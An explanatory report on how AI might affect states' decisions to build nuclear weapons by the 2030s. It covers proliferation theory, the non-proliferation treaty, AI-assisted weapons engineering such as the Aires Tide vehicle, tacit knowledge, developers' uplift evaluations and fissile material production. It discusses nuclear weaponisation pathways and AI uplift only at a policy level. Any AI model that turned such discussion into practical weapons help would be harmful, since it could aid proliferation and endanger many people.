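# How AI could affect states' decisions to build nuclear weapons by the 2030s

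## What does it take to build a nuclear weapon, and why do states try?

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons. It is called horizontal when a state without nuclear weapons acquires them, and vertical when a state that already has them builds more or better ones. Nine states have them today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearly survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, whose government does not publicly admit to having them. South Africa built six in the 1980s and later dismantled them. Much of the scholarship on proliferation tries to explain why so few states have nuclear weapons when the technology is more than eighty years old.

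Artificial intelligence (AI) has become relevant to the spread of nuclear weapons because governments and laboratories now use it for work that once took scarce specialists or weeks of computing, such as simulating physical processes, running industrial plants, sorting satellite images and estimating what a rival might do next. Whether this increases the number of nuclear-armed states depends on what has stopped other states from building the weapons so far.

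### The stages of a programme

To make a nuclear weapon, a state first needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, to low levels for reactor fuel and to high levels for weapons. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant chemically separates it from the spent fuel. Both routes require expensive plants that also have civilian uses. This overlap has been a problem from the start, because a country with an enrichment plant for reactor fuel already owns much of what it would need to make weapon material.

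The next step is weaponisation, which turns fissile material into a deliverable weapon. The state must design the device, make and test its non-nuclear parts, and make it small and sturdy enough to carry. It also needs a way to deliver the weapon, usually an aircraft or a missile, and crews and procedures to keep it under control. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job and can't fully learn from written instructions.

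Outsiders can detect some of these activities far more easily than others. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that enrichment and reprocessing produce emissions that sensors can pick up or need large facilities that satellites can photograph, whereas a team can do weaponisation work in small laboratories or spread it over several sites. Inspectors and intelligence services have therefore long concentrated on fissile material, which is hard to get and hard to hide. Estimates of existing arsenals also rely on it. For example, SIPRI estimates that North Korea may have 60 assembled warheads and has enough fissile material for at least 30 more.

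The approach has a gap because a state can enrich uranium lawfully, under inspection, and so finish the most visible part of the work before it turns to weaponisation.

### Latency, and the routes to a weapon

Nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having decided to do so, is not rare. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. It also counted 57 countries that were running or building power or research reactors.

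Breakout is the move from latent capability to making a weapon, and how long it would take a given country is hard to estimate. According to *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), Sagan concluded in 2010 that any general measure of latency "is likely to be a chimera", because latency depends on technical, economic and political considerations. Any claim that AI has halved a country's breakout time therefore relies on an uncertain estimate of how long breakout would have taken without AI.

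Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, asked instead how states pursue the bomb. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, named four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), arranges them as a decision tree. A state that faces no acute security threat may still hedge, collecting the relevant technology to keep its options open. A threatened state that a great power has formally promised to protect tends to hedge too, making sure it could move fast if the promise failed. A threatened state without such a promise hedges until there is agreement at home that it should have the bomb. Its strategy then depends on whether outsiders could stop the programme. A state too strong to stop can sprint, while a weaker one has to hide unless a major power has its own reasons to tolerate the programme, which allows sheltered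 pursuit.

Japan is Narang's main example of hedging. Its civilian nuclear industry also serves as what Satoshi Morimoto, then defence minister, called a "latent deterrent". Narang argues that whenever the region grows more dangerous, Japanese leaders hint publicly that the country could build nuclear weapons, and the United States responds by reaffirming its promise to protect Japan.

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin reportedly told the heads of the Soviet nuclear programme to provide atomic weapons in the shortest possible time, and the country had one by 1949.

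South Africa built its six weapons in secret between 1980 and 1989, kept them disassembled at a secret location, destroyed them in 1991 and disclosed them only in 1993. In MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, Narang calls the country "every hider's inspiration", but says it is the only hider that succeeded. Iraq, Libya and Syria also tried to build weapons in secret and failed. Israeli jets bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, when, according to Narang, the government was within weeks of finishing it.

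Sheltered pursuit, the remaining strategy, needs a patron. The United States was Pakistan's patron after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it cared more about opposing Moscow than about stopping a Pakistani bomb.

Of the 29 states that Narang counts as having made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build a bomb and ten succeeded. Only six of those ten sprinted, although sprinting tends to dominate the popular picture of proliferation. Scholars have treated it as the default too, according to a review of Narang's book from NDU Press (2024), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University. Narang expects hedgers and hiders to matter most in future, because most of the remaining candidates are vulnerable to attack or economic pressure. His decision tree matches over 85 per cent of the historical cases, which is a good fit, but he already knew their outcomes. Shaw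 points out a more serious limitation, which is that Narang studied only states that at some time explored the nuclear option, so his theory cannot explain why most countries never did.

### Why states want the bomb

Latency concerns supply, the means that a state has. Demand is a separate matter, and scholars disagree about it more.

Sagan set out three accounts of why states build nuclear weapons. In the security model, they do so to protect themselves against foreign threats, especially nuclear ones. As George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, put it, "Proliferation begets proliferation." The American bomb prompted the Soviet one. China built its own after American nuclear threats in the 1950s and a falling-out with Moscow. India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. In the domestic politics model, the bomb is a tool that people inside the state, such as bureaucrats and politicians,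 use to advance their own interests. In the norms model, a government acquires nuclear weapons, or gives them up, because of what the act signals about the country's modernity and identity, which is roughly what people mean by status.

Sagan thought that each model explains some cases well and others badly, and that the remedies conflict. A US promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons calms the ally's fears, but it also implies that nuclear weapons are useful, which weakens the norm against them.

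In *Nuclear Politics*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2016) tried to repair the security model by accounting for how other states respond. They argue that a state acquires nuclear weapons only when it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing when the security benefit of a bomb exceeds the cost of the programme. It has the opportunity when no adversary can credibly threaten to attack the programme before it is complete. An adversary will strike only if it expects a strike to do it less harm than living with the new nuclear state, so the threat is credible only against some countries.

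Conventional military strength reduces what a state gains from a bomb, but it also makes enemies hesitate to attack while the state builds one. A weak state would gain a great deal from a bomb but cannot protect the work. A reliable ally removes the reason to want a bomb, while an ally that is committed but not wholly trusted can leave that reason in place and still deter attacks during the work. Debs and Monteiro find that proliferation has happened only when a badly threatened state had either strong conventional forces or an ally it did not fully rely on. They write that no weak state without a nuclear-armed protector has ever succeeded in getting the bomb.

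This does much to explain why so many technically able states have abstained. Some faced no threat that justified the expense. "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid," said Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984. "We have no threats." Others, like West Germany and Japan, relied on an American security guarantee. Taiwan gave up its effort when the United States threatened to abandon it, but the same threat failed with Israel, which was strong enough to carry on alone. Saddam Hussein's Iraq badly wanted a bomb but could not have stopped a stronger enemy from destroying its program.

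Other scholars explain differently why some states don't build nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen argues that governing elites who want trade and foreign investment tend to avoid a bomb because it would isolate them, while those who favour self-sufficiency tend not to mind the isolation. Maria Rublee credits the international norm against proliferation that took hold from the 1960s. Debs and Monteiro reply that many inward-looking governments, including Egypt's and Libya's, never got a bomb. They add that six of today's nuclear powers built theirs before the non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970, so the norm cannot explain why those six built weapons and others did not. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, a recent reply to Sagan, also favours the security explanation, arguing that domestic politics and norms matter but depend on how secure a country is.

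The security account seems the best supported of the three explanations of which states got the bomb, but it depends on how states perceive threats. Debs and Monteiro claim that no state has acquired nuclear weapons without perceiving its surroundings as highly threatening. Generals, politicians and intelligence agencies produce that perception, so domestic politics or a computer forecast can influence it.

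The theory also depends on detection technology, because a weak, unprotected state could still get a bomb if nobody noticed until it was finished. Debs and Monteiro say that this has never happened and that the surveillance and inspection available in 2016 made it highly unlikely. South Africa is only a partial counterexample, since the United States suspected the programme but knew little about it. Their judgement could become outdated as detection changes.

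### The treaty and its inspectors

The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty is a bargain in which the five states that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) agree to pursue disarmament, the other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A member may lawfully leave on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests require it.

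The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors the non-nuclear members through safeguards, a system of inspections, material accounts, seals and cameras used to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. For decades, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had run an extensive secret programme that safeguards had largely missed. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that consent to it. National intelligence services use satellites and intercepted communications to detect some of what inspectors miss.

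### The position in late 2026

All of these arrangements are weaker than they were a decade ago. SIPRI put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States hold around 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. The world total has fallen since the Cold War because the two countries dismantled old warheads faster than new ones came into service, but SIPRI expects the trend to reverse. China, with around 620 warheads, is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and France has also announced an increase.

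New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). The inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never properly resumed. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but China has so far resisted, pointing to its much smaller arsenal. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the two-power model of arms control can be extended to three powers.

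The NPT's five-yearly review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed text, for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, cite anonymous diplomats who said the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

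That may be too strong. No member announced that it was leaving, and the treaty's obligations stand whether or not its members can agree on a communiqué, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters the same day. The harm is more gradual, because non-nuclear states gave up the bomb partly in exchange for disarmament and can see that the nuclear powers are building up their arsenals instead.

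### The kinds of AI that matter

"AI" covers very different tools, which affect different parts of a nuclear programme. Most of those in use today rely on machine learning, in which a computer works out statistical rules from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a person. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a year-long study based on surveys and workshops with weapons specialists, concludes from this that today's AI can directly affect a part of weapons work only if someone first turns that part into data or hands it to automated machines. Much nuclear work is still physical and involves metal, chemicals and heavy equipment.

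A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that approximates a slow physics simulation using a fraction of the computation. Engineers run the simulation, which might take a day each time, with many different inputs and train the model on the results. The model can then estimate the result for a new input almost instantly. The estimate is only as good as the original simulation, and it becomes unreliable when the new input is very different from those in the training data.

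Optimisation software searches through many possible designs or settings for the one that best meets a goal, such as lower cost or higher output. Factories and power companies use it routinely. It works well with surrogate models, because a search may need thousands of trial results and a surrogate can approximate them quickly.

Image and signal analysis finds patterns in pictures, sensor readings and records. Allison and Herzog note that the organisation monitoring for nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Intelligence agencies use similar software to look for suspicious purchases in trade and shipping data.

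A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on huge amounts of text that answers questions, writes code and, when connected to other software, carries out tasks. Some LLMs are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which the developer can then no longer control or withdraw. Allison and Herzog see an important commercial difference between LLMs and specialised tools. Companies build a specialised tool when some industry will pay for it, and few will pay for one that mainly helps with bombs. But companies want LLMs to be good at all of mathematics, coding and science, since that sells, and the models gain some competence in weapons-related science as a by-product. Building a weapon takes far more than this competence, and Bajema and Zarka stress that greater capability does not by itself give anyone the intent to build one.

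Governments can also combine these tools for AI threat forecasting, which uses AI to estimate how likely another state is to attack, mobilise or build a weapon. These estimates matter because governments might act on them.

### Striking first

A state launches a pre-emptive strike when it believes it is about to be attacked, for example because the other side is fuelling its missiles. A preventive strike is aimed at a danger that may arise later. The Israeli raid on the Syrian reactor was preventive, since Syria had no bomb. American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could get nuclear weapons, and in the 1960s they considered a strike on China's programme.

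A pre-emptive strike is based on an assessment of what an enemy is doing now, while a preventive strike is based on a prediction of what it will be able and willing to do years from now. Governments blur the two terms, often on purpose, because pre-emption sounds more like self-defence.

### Where AI could enter the decision

AI could affect a state's decision to build nuclear weapons in three ways. First, surrogate models, optimisation software or LLMs could make the work cheaper or let a smaller team manage it. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, this would lower the cost that a government weighs against the benefit. Second, AI could change how easily other states can detect a programme. Rivals can still stop a programme they discover early, so better detection would reduce a state's opportunity to build a weapon, and better concealment would restore it. Third, AI could make leaders think an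 enemy is more dangerous, or an attack more likely, than they otherwise would.

These effects could discourage some states from building a bomb and encourage others. Better surveillance might persuade one government that it could never hide a programme. It might persuade another that its rivals can now find everything it has, so it should get a bomb before they act.

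## Can AI speed up the design of nuclear weapons?

AI already helps to design equipment for at least one country's nuclear weapons programme. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, has published a fairly detailed account of one example, Aires Tide, an eleven-foot cone that measures the heat and vibration a weapon would meet on the way to its target. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), presents it as a template for developing future weapons faster. Aires Tide is not a weapon and contains no nuclear explosive, so it shows how AI can help with the engineering around a warhead but is only indirect evidence about designing the warhead itself.

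### How the laboratories made Aires Tide

Engineers gave the AI specifications for the vehicle and the instruments it had to carry, and the AI produced thousands of initial designs. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, then ran simulations to reduce the number of options. The engineers and the AI revised the remaining designs over many rounds. According to Williams's essay in War on the Rocks, people made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

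Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia National Laboratories, explains the middle steps in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. His team connected the AI to the modelling software its engineers already used. If an engineer wanted a structure that holds the payload in place but does not heat up in the atmosphere, the AI would run the relevant simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Engineers used to do this by hand, and Turner says setting up the simulations took nearly all of their time.

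The laboratories then 3D-printed the body as seven nested pieces in less than six days, according to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*.

NNSA (2026) claims that this made the vehicle 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. The Sandia newsletter reports five months instead of the usual two years, which is closer to five times faster. Williams says that an ordinary test vehicle costs one to two million dollars and expects each flight test to cost perhaps a tenth as much. These figures may measure different things, and they all come from the agency and its laboratories. Turner says that Sandia has cost and time data from similar projects for comparison, but the public accounts give only the resulting ratios.

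The figures also don't separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing. Printing seven pieces at once would have saved time even if people had drawn them all. The five months leave out some of the preparation, too. Williams writes that an industry team spent most of a year installing its AI model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network, and work on Aires Tide started that October.

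In May 2026 the laboratories dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Utah and recovered one of them. The agency calls both flights successful. But a balloon drop is far gentler than a warhead's return from space, and Sandia describes the vehicle as a concept demonstrator that it does not intend to produce.

Williams compares Aires Tide with Tallboy, a British bomb of the Second World War that was expensive to make and depended on the talent of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. The principal designer of Aires Tide, he says, was a machine. If the same became true of warheads, a country could do without some of the specialists whose scarcity has limited weapons programmes in the past. But the Aires Tide project also used three weapons laboratories, a production plant and two of the world's most powerful computers, so it shows that AI can save time for an organisation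 that already has nearly everything else it needs.

### The Genesis Mission

Aires Tide was the first public demonstration of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The programme is meant to connect the Department of Energy's supercomputers, laboratories and data into one AI platform and double the productivity of American research within a decade, as Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports. The department has set it 26 challenges. Seven of them focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

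Some of the seven are defensive, such as tracing the origin of radioactive material after an incident. Others concern the arsenal directly. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists one of these as "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence", which is supposed to speed up the handover between the people who design weapons and those who make them. AI would also help schedule and steer experiments on mock weapon materials, and search the department's archive of weapons tests and other nuclear research, some of which survives only as handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film.

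AI was part of American warhead work before Genesis. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a nominee for a senior NNSA post told senators in 2025 that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise every warhead in the stockpile, including for design optimisation. Since 2019, the Vidya project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has worked on machine learning for weapons simulation. Many simulations divide an object into a grid, which can tangle when the material moves a lot, causing the run to fail. A designer fixes this by trial and error, restarting the simulation each time. One of Vidya's tools learns from repeated runs when to adjust the grid, so that the simulation can finish without help. The laboratory also wants a "virtual design assistant" by 2030 that would let one expert do more of the job.

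Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, sees all this as a continuation of past practice. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he told Scientific American, and weapons designers have always used computers. That seems right about the technology, but the purpose may be changing. Williams says he wants weapons beyond those already planned, and quickly enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He argues that a proven ability to field new weapons fast would discourage Russia and China from seeking an advantage with novel weapons of their own. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, warns in a letter to the editor of the *Pleasanton Weekly* that faster design with little public oversight could instead feed an arms race.

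Neither side has direct evidence yet, but the critics have a good point about timing because New START has expired. Foreign governments can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but the photographs don't show how quickly a laboratory could design a new warhead. Governments will have to guess, and cautious military planners usually overestimate a rival's speed.

No other nuclear-armed state is known to have published anything as specific as the Aires Tide accounts. France and Britain say they rely on supercomputers and laboratory experiments instead of test explosions, but they disclose little about how they use AI in that work. Scientists at China's main weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, publish research on simulation and machine learning. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the academy had repeatedly obtained advanced American chips despite export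 restrictions. This suggests that the academy wants computing power, but it doesn't show how the academy uses it. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea disclose even less. Most of the evidence is American, but the United States is unusually open about such projects, so its share of the activity may be smaller than its share of the evidence.

### Why old test data matters

Much of AI's promise for weapons laboratories comes from surrogate models. A designer can use a surrogate to screen many candidates, then run the full simulation on the few that look best. Adding those results to the training data makes the surrogate more accurate for the designs of interest. Aires Tide took a similar approach, searching widely and then checking a few candidates closely, although it is not clear from public accounts whether it used surrogates.

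The saving in time is real, but a surrogate has two sources of error. Suppose that S is the surrogate's estimate for a design, C is what the full computer simulation would give, and R is what would happen in reality. Then

|S − R| ≤ |S − C| + |C − R|.

The first term on the right is the surrogate's failure to match the simulation, which any country with a large computer can reduce by running more simulations. The second term is the simulation's failure to match the world. To reduce it, a laboratory has to correct the simulation against measurements of real events, because more runs won't help.

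Real data on how a complete nuclear weapon performs comes from nuclear explosions. By the Arms Control Association's count, the United States has conducted 1,030 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, Britain and China 45 each, and North Korea six. The results are among these governments' most closely guarded secrets. A state building its first nuclear weapon has no such results, and cannot get any without setting off an explosion that the rest of the world would probably notice.

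Even the American archive is small by the standards of machine learning, where training sets often contain millions of examples. This is why Livermore lists using "sparse data" among Vidya's research aims. Its staff can partly compensate by building known physics into the models and by running new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In fusion research, for example, Livermore says an AI-driven model predicted days in advance that a 2022 laser experiment would achieve ignition, meaning that the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered to it. The forecast was impressive because nobody had done this before, but the laboratory had years of earlier laser shots at the same facility to learn from.

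So AI should help established nuclear powers improve their arsenals more than it helps other states acquire nuclear weapons, at least in design. The established powers have the data and staff to check what a model proposes, and a backlog of warheads to modernise. Bajema and Zarka reach a similar conclusion in their nuclear findings, which they title "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". The United States may also benefit more than China, because it has more than twenty times as many nuclear tests to learn from.

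This argument applies less to a state that wants a crude first weapon, which may not need much test data. Such data is most valuable for refined designs, in which small errors matter. South Africa would have had too little data to get much out of a modern surrogate model, but it built its bombs with 1980s computers and without any confirmed nuclear test. Whether AI would help a newcomer therefore depends largely on what other obstacles the state faces and whether AI could make them easier to overcome.

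### Tacit knowledge

Designing nuclear weapons takes experience as well as equations and computer programs, according to designers at Los Alamos and Livermore whom the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers had to judge whether a simulation was trustworthy in a particular case, or whether a small departure from an earlier design was harmless. They learned this by working beside experienced designers and by seeing their own predictions succeed or fail in tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the world stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die out with the people who had it. A later generation would have the documents but would need to reinvent part of the craft.

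They also pointed out that the programmes that followed the American one took longer than it did, although their scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, and still needed four years from the end of the war to build a bomb. Britain, which had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos, decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952.

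These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear, because both countries were recovering from the war and had to build reactors and chemical plants to make plutonium, which alone could explain much of the delay. They do show that a government can have a good description of a bomb for years before it builds one.

Allison and Herzog think LLMs may weaken this barrier. A model trained on scientific papers and technical manuals could guide less experienced staff through parts of weaponisation and, unlike a manual, answer follow-up questions. They cite Kaplow and Musto (2025), among others, for the idea that machine-generated expertise may soon replace some of the skilled people a programme has traditionally needed. In Allison and Herzog's worst case, the best AI systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

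The disagreement depends on what "tacit" means. Some know-how is tacit only because nobody has written it down, or because it is scattered across thousands of documents. An LLM could plausibly reconstruct much of this, particularly where civilian engineers face similar problems. Other know-how is manual skill, such as a machinist's. Advice helps, but the person still has to practise with the material and spoil some of it. The designers in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study described a third kind, the judgement they developed by comparing their predictions with secret test results. An LLM that has never seen those results has had no chance to develop the same judgement, however well it reasons about physics.

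Montgomery (2025) argues that states may struggle to bring new technologies into their nuclear programmes, because weak institutions have often struggled with complex hardware. Allison and Herzog respond that AI is different because commercial use has spread it so widely that most states will already have people who know how to work with it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the army's drone operations.

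The analogy supports the narrow claim that a government will be able to find competent AI users, but it gives weaker support to the claim that AI can substitute for weapons engineers. Ukraine's hobbyists had already built, flown and crashed many drones, and the army needed that hands-on practice. No hobby gives people equivalent experience with nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog also acknowledge that current models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than that of human researchers, which is a serious defect in work where a newcomer has few ways to check an answer.

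### The Nth Country Experiment

Both sides of this debate assume that design knowledge is scarce. The Livermore laboratory tested that assumption in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, which aimed to see how easily another country might become a nuclear power.

The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience of weapons. It asked them to design a nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield using only public information. They could describe an experiment on paper, and the laboratory's specialists would tell them how it would turn out. David Dobson and Robert Selden did most of the work, which began in 1964 and took nearly three years. The laboratory judged their design credible.

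Two capable beginners reached that point with the libraries of the 1960s, before the internet or LLMs. This suggests that basic design knowledge has not been the main barrier to nuclear weapons for a long time, and that an AI that supplies it would remove only a small obstacle.

Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument still holds. Dobson and Selden never built anything, so the experiment did not test manufacturing, where manual skill matters most. Experts at Livermore also answered their questions about experiments, which a real newcomer would have to run itself. An LLM could now offer answers, but the two physicists could trust the Livermore staff's answers because they were based on real weapons experience.

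AI could still make weapon design faster or let fewer people do it. That would shorten the whole programme only if design were causing the delay, and the delay usually comes from obtaining fissile material. The states most likely to benefit are hedgers with advanced industries, which already have engineers, laboratories and large computers. Such a state could do more preparatory design work with a small team, then finish the rest sooner if it later decided to build a weapon. A poor country with a weak industrial base would gain much less, because AI would suggest things its workshops could not make.

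3D printing may narrow that gap somewhat. Bajema and Zarka think it could extend AI's effects from the computer to the physical world, and Aires Tide is a real example of AI and 3D printing used together. But Sandia's engineers found that their industry partners could not print the fuselage at the scale and speed Sandia needed, so a newcomer could not assume it could buy the equipment.

### What the developers have published

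AI companies test how much their LLMs could help with dangerous weapons. They publish the results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. The cards contain a lot about biology but very little about nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's February 2025 system card for deep research, an AI tool for long research tasks, reported on multiple-choice tests of nuclear knowledge. It said the assessment was limited because OpenAI had used only unclassified information. Two months later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which dangerous abilities to monitor, and moved nuclear and radiological risk from its formally tracked categories to a list for further research.

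Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 states that the company does not run its own tests of nuclear risk. The NNSA has evaluated Anthropic's models since 2024 and shares only high-level results and guidance with the company, which has used them to develop safeguards but does not publish them. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors with chemical or biological weapons, although it had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons of those kinds. That threshold does not cover nuclear weapons, but states with weapons programmes are among the best-resourced threat actors, so it would be rash to assume that only amateurs could gain from AI.

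Government evaluators have not filled the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute has published far more on biology, chemistry and hacking than on nuclear weapons. The NNSA has the models and the classified knowledge needed to check their answers, but it has an obvious reason not to publish detailed results, because a proliferator could use them to learn which answers to believe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading AI developers, describes the same difficulty from the companies' side in its *Research Update* (2026). Without realistic information about threats, companies find it hard to design a useful test or decide what result should count as dangerous. The experts the Forum consulted said that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. But they were discussing sabotage and theft from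 civilian sites, and a government that can make its own material is in a different position.

The public therefore knows very little about how good current models are at nuclear weapons work. The lack of published warnings is weak reassurance, because the evaluators would probably keep an alarming result secret too.

### A test of hands-on help

The closest good evidence on practical work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and LLMs. Both groups attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

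On the study's main measure, 5.2 per cent of the LLM group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the internet group. That is about four people against five, and the difference was not statistically significant. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. With the tasks pooled, people in the LLM group were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the plausible range ran from moderately less likely to more than twice as likely.

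LLMs do very well on written biology questions, but in the trial they helped with laboratory work far less than those scores might have led one to expect. The trial is therefore a useful check on claims based on exams. However, so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a real benefit, and its results suggest that a modest one is likely.

The biology trial's result applies only imperfectly to nuclear weapons. A state would employ teams of trained engineers for years, and they would be better than novices at asking precise questions and noticing bad answers. That could make AI more useful than it was in the trial. But biologists publish detailed protocols for much of their work, while the most relevant nuclear knowledge is secret and largely missing from the models' training data. Biology students can also repeat a failed experiment with little loss, whereas a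 mistake with scarce fissile material does a programme much more harm, and AI cannot replace the lost material.

The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and general AI progress has been fast. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with the length doubling about every 89 days since 2024. METR later reduced its figures for recent models by up to a fifth, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at a little over four months, using a stricter success rate. Forecasts for the 2030s vary widely. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as the expected date of the first general AI system.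 The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) gave 2050 for a demanding version of the same milestone, assuming it arrives this century. If the first forecast is right, a government that starts a weapons programme in the early 2030s might have AI systems as able as its scientists at most desk work, whereas under the second it would have better versions of today's tools. METR's tasks are mostly software work, however, so progress on them is weak evidence of how soon AI could help a workshop make a difficult part correctly.

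## Can AI make fissile material easier to produce?

Producing fissile material has usually been the longest and most expensive part of a nuclear weapons programme, and the most visible to outsiders. Most of the work is building the plants, getting the equipment to run reliably and keeping it running until the state has enough material. AI would have to help with this work to bring a first bomb much closer.

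Most of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went to producing fissile material. The project cost about $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and $390 million for Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost $74 million. The two production sites together therefore cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos.

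Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, adds in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that 73 per cent of the money went on "plant" (probably construction and other one-off purchases) and the rest on operations. A tool that halved operating costs would therefore have cut the total by only about 13 per cent. Wellerstein thinks the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. His example is wartime Germany, whose physicists understood nearly as much but whose programme never came close to industrial production.

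These figures exaggerate what a programme would cost today. The United States paid for several production methods at once because it was in a hurry, and the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates uranium isotopes, has since made enrichment much cheaper. But *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 32 specialists, still calls fissile material the most significant technological barrier to a bomb. Later programmes support this. Iraq spent ten years and $1 billion without making any weapons-grade uranium, according to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012). Iran worked for 25 years before it began to accumulate uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which is below weapons grade.

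### Three industrial uses of AI

*AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to work out what AI could do for producing fissile material, a topic that research on AI and nuclear weapons had largely ignored. It starts with the AI that factories already use, which it sorts into anomaly detection, automated optimisation and automated discovery.

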